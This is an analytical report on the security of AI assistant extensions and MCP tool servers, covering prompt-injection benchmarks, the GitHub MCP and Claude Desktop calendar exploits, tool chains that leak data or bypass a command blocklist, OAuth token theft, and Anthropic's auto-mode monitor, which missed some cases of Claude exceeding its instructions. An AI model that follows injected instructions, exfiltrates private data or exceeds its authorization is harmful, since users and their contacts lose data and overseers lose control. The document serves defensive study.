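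Attackers succeed far more often when they can practice. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.9% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.9% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's extra filters, those rates were 12.8% and 18.2%. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions because actual attackers rarely know the exact setting or get so many tries. That is a fair point about attacks from a stranger's web page, but the developer of an extension knows the extension's setting very well and can practice on a private copy of the assistant.

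In that test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. A separate Anthropic filter looks for dangerous hacking requests and passes them to Opus 4.8, and it did this with about 64% of the requests in the test. The filter therefore made the assistant more vulnerable to the attacks being tested. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

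In the same tests, reasoning did not consistently make models easier to manipulate. With reasoning on, the trained attacker's success rate fell from 40.3% to 19.5% against Claude Sonnet 5 but rose slightly against Opus 5.

These results are recent but not the latest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

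TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in the chat. The failure rate was higher for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as they would from an extension. The security vendor NeuralTrust cites scores from OpenAI's system card of 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calling, the general way a model requests a tool. If a score of 1 means that no attack worked, about one in eleven succeeded through function calling. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which resists prompt injection better.

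Google has disclosed less. VentureBeat notes that the Gemini 3 model card described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates, so outside tests such as Gray Swan's are more informative.

None of these published scores clearly covers an extension that is itself hostile. Anthropic tests coding, tool use, control of a computer screen and browsing, and defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in content that an agent processes during a task. Its card describes no test with a poisoned tool description or a malicious skill. OpenAI's connector score may not cover a hostile extension either, because a test can put hostile text into the emails that a connector returns without making the connector itself hostile. According to VentureBeat, the card for the older GPT-5.2 included a benchmark called PlugInject, whose name suggests plugins, but did not give separate success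 rates for each attack route.

| Where the hostile text was | Test | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Wang and colleagues, models from 2025 and earlier | The model used a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose | 36.5% on average |
| Skill | Yang and colleagues | The agent stated that it would run the command | 95.5–96.1% (Gemini CLI), 71.6–74.0% (Qwen Code) |
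| Skill | *One Skill, Two Masters*, on Skill-Inject | The attack took effect and the agent finished the task | 77.9% (Claude Code with Haiku 5.5), 62.6% (Antigravity with Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Content met during a task | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one of 15 attempts worked | 1.0% (Fable 5.1), 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

The gaps between the rows make it risky to assume that a low attack success rate on ordinary content carries over to installed extensions. They do not measure how much more dangerous a skill is than a web page, because the rows differ in their models, attacks and definitions of success. Even a very low rate would matter for a popular extension. If a hostile description worked in 0.1% of sessions and 100,000 people each used the extension once, about 100 would be affected.

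### What training, filters and disclosure can do

Model training seems to work well where the rule is simple. The steady fall in Claude's scores suggests that a model can learn to treat web pages and tool results as information only, but treating skills that way would make them useless. Developers can instead train models to refuse harmful steps wherever they come from, or to leave out steps the task doesn't need. Qwen Code sometimes left out unneeded steps, which didn't require it to recognize an attack. Neither approach helps much when the hostile instruction changes a necessary step, such as which address an email goes to. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and some researchers have turned to designs that separate instructions from data.

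Filters can work before an extension runs or while it is in use, and *MCPSecBench* (2025) divides existing protections for tool servers in the same way. A scanner such as MCP-Scan can examine a tool description before the model processes it. This should catch crude attacks with little effort, but a subtle one may resemble an ordinary usage note.

Anthropic's filters, called "probes", check tool results during use for text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the trained-attacker test, they greatly reduced the attack success rate for Opus 5, but only from 19.5% to 15.8% for Sonnet 5 with reasoning. This kind of check suits tool results, which rarely need to contain instructions, but it would flag nearly every line of a skill, because skills are made up of instructions.

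Claude Code's default mode adds a filter that blocks the model's tool calls when they look dangerous. This seems more promising for extensions, because a command that sends out private keys is dangerous whether the instruction came from a web page, a skill or a tool description. With both layers active, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios. Calls that look normal are harder to catch. An email to an unfamiliar address is not suspicious in itself, so the filter would have to compare it with the user's request. Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of check.

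Invariant Labs proposed that hosts show users the full tool descriptions and mark which parts the model receives. This would let security researchers and careful administrators inspect the text, and make crude attacks riskier for their publishers. Most users would gain little, since someone with ten servers might face dozens of technical descriptions. Advance disclosure can't cover tool results, because they don't exist until the tool has run.

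Showing users what a call will send is probably more useful than showing them the tool's description. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, the call contained the attacker's address, so a prompt that prominently displayed the recipient would have given the user a good chance of noticing the swap. Such a prompt would not have revealed the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent.

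## Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

Data can end up in the wrong place even when no extension is malicious. The extensions' results share one context, so the model can copy data from one extension's result into a call to another. Reviewers may have approved both extensions, but nobody has approved moving the data between them.

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with no attacker involved. The researchers gave five models eight harmless tool servers and routine tasks, such as migrating a project or exporting a table, and planted fake passwords and keys in the files and databases. Some tasks told the model to copy everything, so the researchers looked mainly at those that asked only for a summary, report or script, where the model could have left the credentials out. Credentials still crossed a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending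 on the model.

This included copying a credential from a settings file into a report on the same computer, which does not in itself expose it to an outsider, although people do share reports. Rates varied widely by route, from zero to 74.4% for GPT-5.4 across different kinds of task. Specific instructions to the model cut the overall rate to as little as 0.3%, but general reminders had little effect and the benefit varied between models.

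### The three-part condition

An attacker can make an assistant send out private data. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an assistant is open to data theft when it can access private data, is exposed to text an attacker could have written, and can send data out.

Tool poisoning requires a hostile extension, but three harmless extensions can each supply one part of an attack. Suppose the user planning the trip to Lisbon has the travel company's tool server, which returns hotel reviews written by strangers. A second extension searches the user's work files, and a third sends calendar invitations. A reviewer could test each one separately and rightly approve it, since the travel server can't open the files, the file search can't send anything, and the calendar tool has no access to private data. But if a hotel review contains a prompt injection, the model might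 search the files and put what it finds into an invitation to the attacker.

Removing any one part prevents this kind of theft, but doing so can be hard. A mailbox extension may supply all three parts by itself, because it can read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies. Willison points out that even loading an image or offering the user a link can carry data out.

A stranger's text and an assistant that can run programs may be all an attacker needs to take over a computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by the security vendor LayerX in February 2026, describes such a case. A calendar entry with hostile instructions could lead Claude to run code through a separate local extension when the user had only asked it to deal with recent events. The figure of 10,000 comes only from LayerX and refers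 to active users who might be exposed, not to victims. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic declined to act, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model".

Willison says that AI companies usually fix such problems in their own products quickly, by closing the route the data took. He thinks they can do nothing for users who combine tools themselves. That seems too pessimistic about the assistant's maker, whose host handles every tool call and could block a suspicious sequence. His view is closer to the truth for the developer of a single extension, who can't see the others.

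### The GitHub tool server

GitHub's official tool server lets an assistant work with a user's code repositories. Some are private, while others are public and let anyone file bug reports, called issues. On May 26, 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how a stranger could use a public repository to reach private ones.

The researchers set up a demonstration account and put a prompt injection in an issue on its public repository. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. Claude read the account's private repositories and published details from them in a proposed change to the public repository. The details included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move abroad.

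This server supplied all three parts of Willison's condition. The German technology site heise online confirms in *Attack via GitHub MCP server* that the demonstration did not exploit a bug in the server, which could access the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. Claude Desktop asks for approval of each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the calls.

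Invariant Labs reported no real victims, and it recommended its own monitoring products as a remedy. It wrote that the attack affected any agent using the server, whatever the model, although its experiments focused on Claude Desktop. In later tests of similar attacks, results differed widely between models.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub could not solve the problem just by patching the server. GitHub did make the attack harder in August 2025, when it began scanning its remote server's calls to public repositories and blocking those that contain passwords or keys (GitHub, 2025). This would probably not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a password. GitHub acknowledged that the scan does not catch other kinds of data.

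In December GitHub made three further changes. The server now removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues before the model receives them, which doesn't stop instructions written in visible text. Users can enable single tools instead of whole groups, and they can turn on Lockdown mode, which keeps the model from receiving public content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the repository. This mode would have blocked the issue in the demonstration, but it is optional, and many maintainers want an assistant precisely to help with bug reports from strangers.

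Lockdown mode was later found to have its own flaw. When several people shared one running copy of the server, lockdown mode used the first person's credentials to decide which content was safe for everyone. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, this could let untrusted text reach the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected.

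### Attacks across several servers

The GitHub server is unusual in supplying all three parts. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,360 tool servers with 12,230 tools and ran the risky-looking tools to check what they could do. It found that 370 servers (27.2%) supplied at least one part, but only two supplied all three.

A store that looked only for servers with all three parts would find just two, but users combine servers. The researchers counted 128 servers that bring in outside text, 155 that can read private data and 96 that can send data out. That allows roughly 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each part, though few people would install any particular combination.

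The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools, nine of them with tools from different servers, and tried each chain ten times in Cursor. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think the model was unlikely to use such unrelated tools together.

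Cursor ran without approval prompts in these tests, which matches some real use. The researchers cite published usage statistics showing full automatic approval at about 20% among new users and over 40% among experienced ones.

The choice of model made a large difference. In a further test of one chain in five hosts, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts. Today's leading models probably resist these particular attacks too, but extensions still determine how much damage a successful attack can do.

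### What SCAN-MCP found inside single servers

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for unsafe chains on a much larger scale. They collected 10,121 tool servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025 and analyzed them with a system called SCAN-MCP. It locates the code behind each tool and uses language models to work out what the tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools in a server, a model then judges whether the first could supply input to the second or enable it. Fixed rules discard implausible chains and limit the rest to four tools each.

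One server had a tool that ran commands but blocked dangerous ones, and another that saved files. The first tool checked only the text of a command, so an attacker could put a forbidden action in a saved file and then run the file. In a browser-automation server, ordinary tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading could together send a private file to an attacker's website. The vendor of one widely used browser-automation server initially called a report of this problem out of scope, but patched the upload tool about two weeks later.

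SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reported findings, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains. A reported finding is still only a prediction. A language model has drafted a demonstration and stated what effect it should have, but nobody has run it. Analysts tested all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers in isolated machines:

| Type of report | Tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 130 | 105 | 81% |
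| Chain of tools | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| All | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. To check that the combination mattered, the researchers ran the last tool in each chain alone, from the same starting conditions, and it never reproduced the harmful effect. The scanners Semgrep, AI-Infra-Guard and mcp-scanner, as configured for the comparison, reported no chains on the same servers.

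The tests are too limited to show that 95% of the 8,422 reported chains, or about 8,000, are dangerous. Only 20 chains were tested, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 75%, even if the sample were perfectly representative. It was not representative, because none of the tested chains came from servers with 50 or more tools, which produced almost 31% of all chain reports. Several reports may also describe the same underlying mistake.

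The confirmed findings also undercount the real problems. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports failed confirmation only because the analysts lacked a login or service the tool needed. Without its filters, SCAN-MCP led analysts to 44 more real findings, including eight chains, but also produced far more false alarms.

The analysts confirmed sequences by calling the tools themselves, which showed that a sequence could cause harm but not how often an attacker could get an assistant to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues did test how often this worked, but for only ten chains.

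SCAN-MCP looks only for chains within a single server. The researchers left out cross-server chains because data can pass between servers in too many ways to analyze reliably at that scale. The prevalence of working cross-server chains therefore remains unmeasured.

### Why approving one item at a time falls short

Suppose a user has five extensions with eight tools each. Any of the 40 tools could run first and any of the other 39 second, which gives 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. Order matters because reading a file and then sending a message is riskier than sending the message first. Each extension contains 8 × 7 = 56 of these pairs, so someone reviewing the five extensions separately could see only 280 of the 1,560.

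| Extensions with eight tools each | Ordered pairs | Pairs inside one extension | Share a separate review could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 100% |
| 2 | 240 | 112 | 47% |
| 5 | 1,560 | 280 | 18% |
| 10 | 6,320 | 560 | 9% |

For sequences of three different tools, the share falls to just under 3% with five extensions. Most pairs are harmless, so these numbers measure how much goes unexamined, not how much is dangerous. A store can't close the gap by reviewing each extension more carefully, because it doesn't know what else the user has installed or will add later.

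A marketplace could check its listings in pairs, as *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) did with 651 skills from ClawHub. Each skill had passed a check for ten risky combinations of abilities, such as reading files and using the network. The same check flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs, but a person's audit of 200 matches suggested that only about 18% of all matches were real risks. The paper estimates that roughly 4% of pairs are risky, if an additional assumption about overlapping matches holds.

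In the same study, models explicitly asked to download and run a program complied most often when no skills were installed, which complicates the case against combinations. The host evidently had enough power already. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the risky call in all 39 direct trials with one set of skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. For assistants that can already run commands, checking pairs of skills may matter less than limiting what the host can do.

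Stores could still help by labeling which part of the three-part condition each tool supplies. A reviewer can often determine this by testing the tool alone, and the host can then combine the labels on everything the user has attached. MCP tools already carry labels such as read-only. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) write that risk is a property of the whole session, and that labels on one tool cannot show what happens when that tool runs with others. They list five open proposals for more labels, some of which would help a host detect when all three parts are present.

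Labels can still be wrong or missing. Warnings would also be frequent, since an ordinary office assistant reads email, searches files and sends messages. Willison advises users to avoid that combination, which is safe but rules out much of what people want extensions for. Restricting where data can go after an assistant has read something private would preserve more of those uses.

The host is better placed than the store to make these checks, because it has the full list of attached extensions. This matters especially when ChatGPT or Claude suggests a new extension during a conversation. Before making the suggestion, the host could check whether the new extension would supply the missing third part.

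## Account access, sign-in tokens and user consent

The harm an extension can do depends largely on which accounts it can access. Users usually grant that access once, on a sign-in screen, and it may last for months. In 2025 and 2026, attackers stole the sign-in tokens that give this access from two AI tool makers and used them to enter other companies' accounts, without needing to manipulate a model.

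### From sign-in to access token

Suppose the user planning the trip to Lisbon wants the travel company's extension to add the flight to their Google calendar. The extension sends the user to Google's own sign-in page, so the travel company never learns the password. The page names the company and lists the permissions it is requesting, called scopes, such as reading or adding events. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token for those scopes.

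This arrangement often involves two tokens. The assistant holds one that lets it call the travel company's server on the user's behalf, and the travel company stores the other, from Google, on its own machines. The two sign-in screens look much alike, so the user may not realize that the second gives the travel company, rather than the assistant's maker, lasting access to their Google account.

Access tokens usually expire fairly soon. To avoid repeated sign-ins, a service may issue a refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. This makes refresh tokens especially useful to a thief.

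According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT encrypts the tokens it stores, creates short-lived access tokens from the refresh tokens, and keeps all of them out of the model's context. A prompt injection therefore can't make the model reveal a token, but it may still get the assistant to use one, as in a confused deputy attack. These precautions don't cover tokens that an extension's developer stores.

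Local tool servers usually skip this process. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification directs them to take credentials from their environment, where other programs on the machine may also be able to read them.

### Permissions wider than the task

An app that adds flights to a calendar needs permission to add events. Its developer may still ask for permission to read and change the whole calendar, to avoid a second request when the app gains new features. Users often have to accept every permission requested or give up the feature.

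Under MCP's rules, hosts should request only the permissions they need, but a general-purpose assistant lacks information about which ones each service requires. Since November 2025, hosts have been advised to request the permissions (scopes) the server specifies for the task or, if it specifies none, all those on its published list. That list should contain only the permissions needed for basic functions, with others requested later, but the server's developer decides what to include.

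Scopes do not limit what the model sends with a tool call. If a flight search tool has a field for the purpose of the trip, the model may fill it in from the conversation, and no consent screen will show this. Iqbal and colleagues counted 35 ChatGPT plugins that could harvest user data, but that count does not measure how much unneeded data the plugins took. OpenAI advises organizations to treat anything they send to a custom tool server as shared with an outside party.

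### Tokens that reach the wrong party

The sign-in process for early ChatGPT plugins had security flaws. In March 2024, Salt Security, which sells protection for the interfaces programs use to exchange data, announced that its Salt Labs researchers had found three kinds (Salt Security, 2024). One was in ChatGPT, which could accept a plugin approval that came from an attacker. ChatGPT would then install a plugin tied to the attacker's credentials on the victim's account, and might forward the victim's messages to that plugin.

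Another flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins. PluginLab did not properly check whose account a request concerned, so an attacker could have gotten into the GitHub account of someone who used the AskTheCode plugin. Several other plugins did not check the address they sent a sign-in code to, so an attacker could have received the code instead of the user. The companies fixed all these flaws quickly, and Salt Security reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

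MCP's current rules would make two of these attacks much harder. A host must prove that it started a sign-in before it can exchange the resulting code for a token, and the sign-in service must check that the return address exactly matches the registered one. PluginLab's mistake was more basic, and developers can repeat it under any standard.

A tool server can also misuse a genuine token by passing it on to another service, which saves the developer from arranging a separate sign-in. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaches one can gain access to the others. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids passing tokens on in this way. A server must reject tokens that were not issued for it, and must obtain a separate token for each service it calls.

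The same principle protects users from look-alike servers. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* gives the example of a fake hotel-booking server whose address differs from the real one by one nearly identical character. The fake server copies the real one's sign-in details, so the user thinks they are granting access to the real company, but the host sends the token to the fake server. MCP now requires the host to state the server's exact address when it requests a token. The sign-in service can then bind the token to that address, and the real server will reject a token issued for the fake one.

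This works only if the sign-in service supports it. A service that does not may ignore the address and issue an ordinary token. The July 2026 rules still include this caveat.

### Tokens stolen from the companies that hold them

Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to sales teams, connects to customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records about their own clients. Salesloft therefore held tokens for many organizations. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen tokens.

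From about August 8 to 18, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. Google threat investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which stopped the thefts.

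Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". Both statements may be accurate, because Google's figure includes organizations that were not confirmed victims, and 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers.

Salesloft at first believed the attack affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection.

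A developer who stores tokens for an assistant's users is exposed to the same kind of theft as Drift, however well the assistant resists prompt injection. Drift itself was not an extension for ChatGPT or Claude.

A 2026 breach began after at least one employee of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, signed up for Context.ai's AI office suite with a work Google account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. The security vendor Trend Micro dates the start of the breach to about February, when malware on a Context.ai employee's computer stole company credentials.

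In March, the attacker got into Context.ai's cloud systems and took users' tokens, one of which gave access to the Vercel employee's Google account. The attacker then reached some of Vercel's internal systems and the credentials of what Vercel called a "limited subset" of its customers. Vercel's investigators said the theft at Context.ai might affect hundreds of the tool's users across many organizations, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026).

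Vercel traced the breach to a small third-party tool, while Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's Google settings had apparently let an employee grant broad access. Either better security at Context.ai or stricter settings at Vercel could have prevented the damage.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Vercel afterwards made customers' new settings encrypted and unreadable by default. Vercel also recommended multi-factor authentication, which is good general advice, but it does not stop someone with a stolen token, and it did not protect Cyberhaven.

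### Consent on other people's behalf

Vercel's customers had not agreed to give Context.ai access to their credentials, and probably had never heard of it. Any extension that opens a mailbox, a shared folder or a chat history similarly exposes other people without their consent.

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT on a Mac to Apple Messages. It can search old conversations, summarize group chats, and draft and send replies. OpenAI wrote the plugin itself, so users do not have to trust an unknown developer, but the consent problem is the same. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person installing the plugin must approve the access, while everyone else in the conversations has no say.

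OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when a request specifically calls for them, and does not build an index of the user's history. These limits reduce how much data leaves the computer. However, the plugin's permissions include Full Disk Access, which covers far more than messages.

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, finds the word "a little too strong" because the user has to turn the feature on. He is right about the user, but the user's permission does not protect their contacts, who cannot tell that the plugin is in use. Apple's encryption protects messages between devices, but not from software that the recipient has allowed to read them.

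The plugin lets ChatGPT search years of a user's conversations at once, including messages the user had forgotten. People could already share a private message with ChatGPT by pasting it or taking a screenshot. OpenAI could reduce the exposure by letting users choose which conversations ChatGPT may search.

Like a mailbox extension, the iMessage plugin meets Willison's condition for data theft by itself, and anyone with the user's phone number can send text that the assistant may read. ChatGPT asks before sending a message, but Shelton notes in *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* that users can let it send messages automatically. Doing so removes the step where they would be most likely to notice an attack.

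In a company, one administrator can grant access for everyone. OpenAI's whitepaper describes a setup where ChatGPT indexes a company's shared files, copies the record of who may read each one, and shows employees only what they could already open. It updates these records hourly, so someone who has just lost access to a file may still be able to find it through ChatGPT for a short time.

### How MCP's sign-in rules developed

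MCP had no authorization rules when it launched, and its maintainers have changed them in every version since:

| Version | Main change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 5, 2024 | No common rules | |
| March 26, 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Each developer had to choose a method |
| June 18, 2025 | Separate sign-in services issue tokens, and hosts name the server each token is for | Malicious servers could obtain tokens that worked elsewhere |
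| November 25, 2025 | A new way for hosts to identify themselves, and permissions requested in stages | Hosts and services often had no prior relationship, and hosts might ask for too much at the start |
| July 28, 2026 | Stricter checks on which sign-in service issued a response or credential | Hosts could confuse one service with another |

With the June 2025 version, tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or verify users (Parecki, 2025). A company could leave both of these difficult tasks to a specialized service, which is less likely to repeat PluginLab's mistake.

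The later changes to registration change how a sign-in service recognizes a host such as ChatGPT. Under the older method, the host registers itself automatically, and the service creates a record for anyone who asks. The vendor Alpic describes this as expensive and open to abuse, and notes that Google and GitHub do not support it. Under the newer method, the host publishes a description of itself at a web address it controls, and the service reads it there. This makes it harder to pose as a well-known online assistant, but a program on the user's computer may still be able to impersonate another program.

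The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses mix-up attacks, in which a hostile sign-in service gets a host to send it a code or token from an honest one. Assistants are particularly exposed because they deal with so many services. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a host must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it, and must never use one service's credentials with another. Hosts may still accept responses without an issuer's name, but the maintainers plan to have hosts reject them later.

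Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that OAuth systems had already used these ideas for years. MCP's maintainers have mostly been adding known protections that the protocol lacked at launch.

The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can now give the model an identifier to send back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to read or plant such an identifier. The risk applies to servers that treat the identifier as proof of identity. A server that also checks whether the identifier belongs to the user named in the access token would reject a stolen one, so the theft described in the article's title depends more on careless implementation than on an unavoidable flaw.

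Older servers can easily fall behind these rules, because authorization is still optional and publishing a new specification does not change servers already running. Deprecated features must stay in the protocol for at least 12 months, so the older registration method will remain until at least July 2027. OpenAI was still recommending that method in June 2026, a month before MCP's maintainers deprecated it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a gradual rollout of the new specification across the company's products.

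In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) expects most servers from MCP's first year to rely on outdated assumptions. This is plausible, but Dhamsania gives no count. Assistants could refuse to connect to such servers, which would push developers to update but also cut users off from tools that still work.

### How people respond to approval prompts

A sign-in screen lists only general permissions, while an approval prompt during a task can show the exact command or message. But these prompts may appear dozens of times a day.

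Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding experiment without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a command that looked clearly dangerous but did no harm if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

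The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. The study covered coding commands, so the rate for sign-in screens or extensions could be quite different. The decline over a session is still a strong reason to use prompts sparingly. Displaying an email's recipient prominently may help a user catch a changed address, but probably not if the user has already seen dozens of prompts that day.

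Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may be about quality, not safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a decision about the whole task. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had turned off at least some permission prompts, either by choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands or by using a mode that skips permission checks.

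### Relying less on the user's approval

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code with a filter for dangerous tool calls. The filter is a model, and it also blocks actions the user did not authorize. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

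The checking model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the results that tools return, so an attacker can't influence it by hiding instructions in those results. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the checking model missed 17%, usually because it treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic acknowledged that people who carefully review every action might be worse off with the automated check. The check also can't protect a token that a developer has already stored elsewhere.

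Narrow scopes limit the damage from a stolen token. A thief can do far less with a token that can only add calendar events than with one that opens a whole work account. Under MCP's staged approach, an extension starts with few permissions and requests more when a task requires them. This makes each request easier to understand, but too many requests will lead users to approve them automatically again.

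If a token leaks, for example through a log file, a short lifetime helps because the token may expire before anyone uses it. MCP's rules recommend short-lived tokens and also require sign-in services to replace refresh tokens regularly for apps that cannot store a secret securely. These measures are less effective if a thief has continuing access to the system where a company stores its refresh tokens, because the thief may be able to obtain the new ones too.

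Companies can limit which apps individual employees may connect to their work accounts. In ChatGPT's enterprise version, an administrator must make an app available before employees can connect their accounts. A similar restriction in Google Workspace would probably have stopped the Vercel employee from giving Context.ai such broad access. It would have protected Drift's customers less, since many of them had presumably approved the product.

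Those customers could still have limited the damage by keeping passwords and access keys out of their Salesforce records. Google advised them to search those records for any credentials and replace them.

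## How common flawed and hostile tool servers are

Several research groups have scanned thousands of tool servers to estimate what share are unsafe. Their figures range from about 1% to 60%, largely because they counted different things.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, reports the most careful of these counts, a census of the official MCP registry.

### The registry census

The registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan collected every entry with its version history, 72,606 versions in all, and downloaded source code wherever an entry led to a working GitHub repository. This produced code for 14,353 servers, about two-thirds of the registry. The percentages exclude the other servers rather than counting them as safe.

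A scanner then searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest one of eight classes of weakness:

| Weakness | What it means | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Estimated real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated exposure | The server accepts connections from other machines or from any website, or has its sign-in check turned off | 1,373 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | The server does not fix the version of other developers' code that it installs | 425 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
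| Unvalidated fetch | The server requests any web address a caller supplies | 191 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection | Text from outside can end up running as a command | 152 | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority | The server takes broader access than its job requires | 127 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets | The code handles passwords or keys carelessly | 99 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Token passthrough | The server forwards a caller's token to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
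| Tool poisoning | A tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model | 0 | 0% | No estimate |

Overall, 15.2% of the scanned servers had at least one finding. Kraishan rates exposure, command injection, token passthrough and tool poisoning as high severity, and 11.1% of servers had a finding in one of those classes.

The scanner only examined code, so it could not determine whether a firewall protects an exposed server or whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. Kraishan traces much of the exposure to the templates and frameworks that developers start from, which make accepting every connection the easiest option. If so, safer defaults in a few frameworks could protect many new servers.

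### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

To measure the scanner's accuracy, Kraishan checked 294 findings and 120 unflagged files by hand. The findings included 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything. The scanner's precision is the share of its findings that are real, and multiplying the flagged share by the precision gives an estimate of the real share.

For unauthenticated exposure, 30 of the 42 findings were real. Scaling by that share lowers the estimate from 9.57% of servers to 6.8%, or from 1,373 servers to about 980. For command injection, only seven of the 42 were real, so the same adjustment lowers the estimate from 1.06% to 0.18%, or from 152 servers to about 25.

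The scanner did much better on exposure because a single line of settings often reveals it. To confirm command injection, someone has to trace where a piece of text comes from and whether it reaches a command, which a search for patterns cannot do. A sample of 42 is small, so the real rate of command injection could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.32%.

Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. This is the sum of the corrected figures for exposure, command injection and token passthrough. Few servers have more than one of these weaknesses, so adding the figures causes little double counting.

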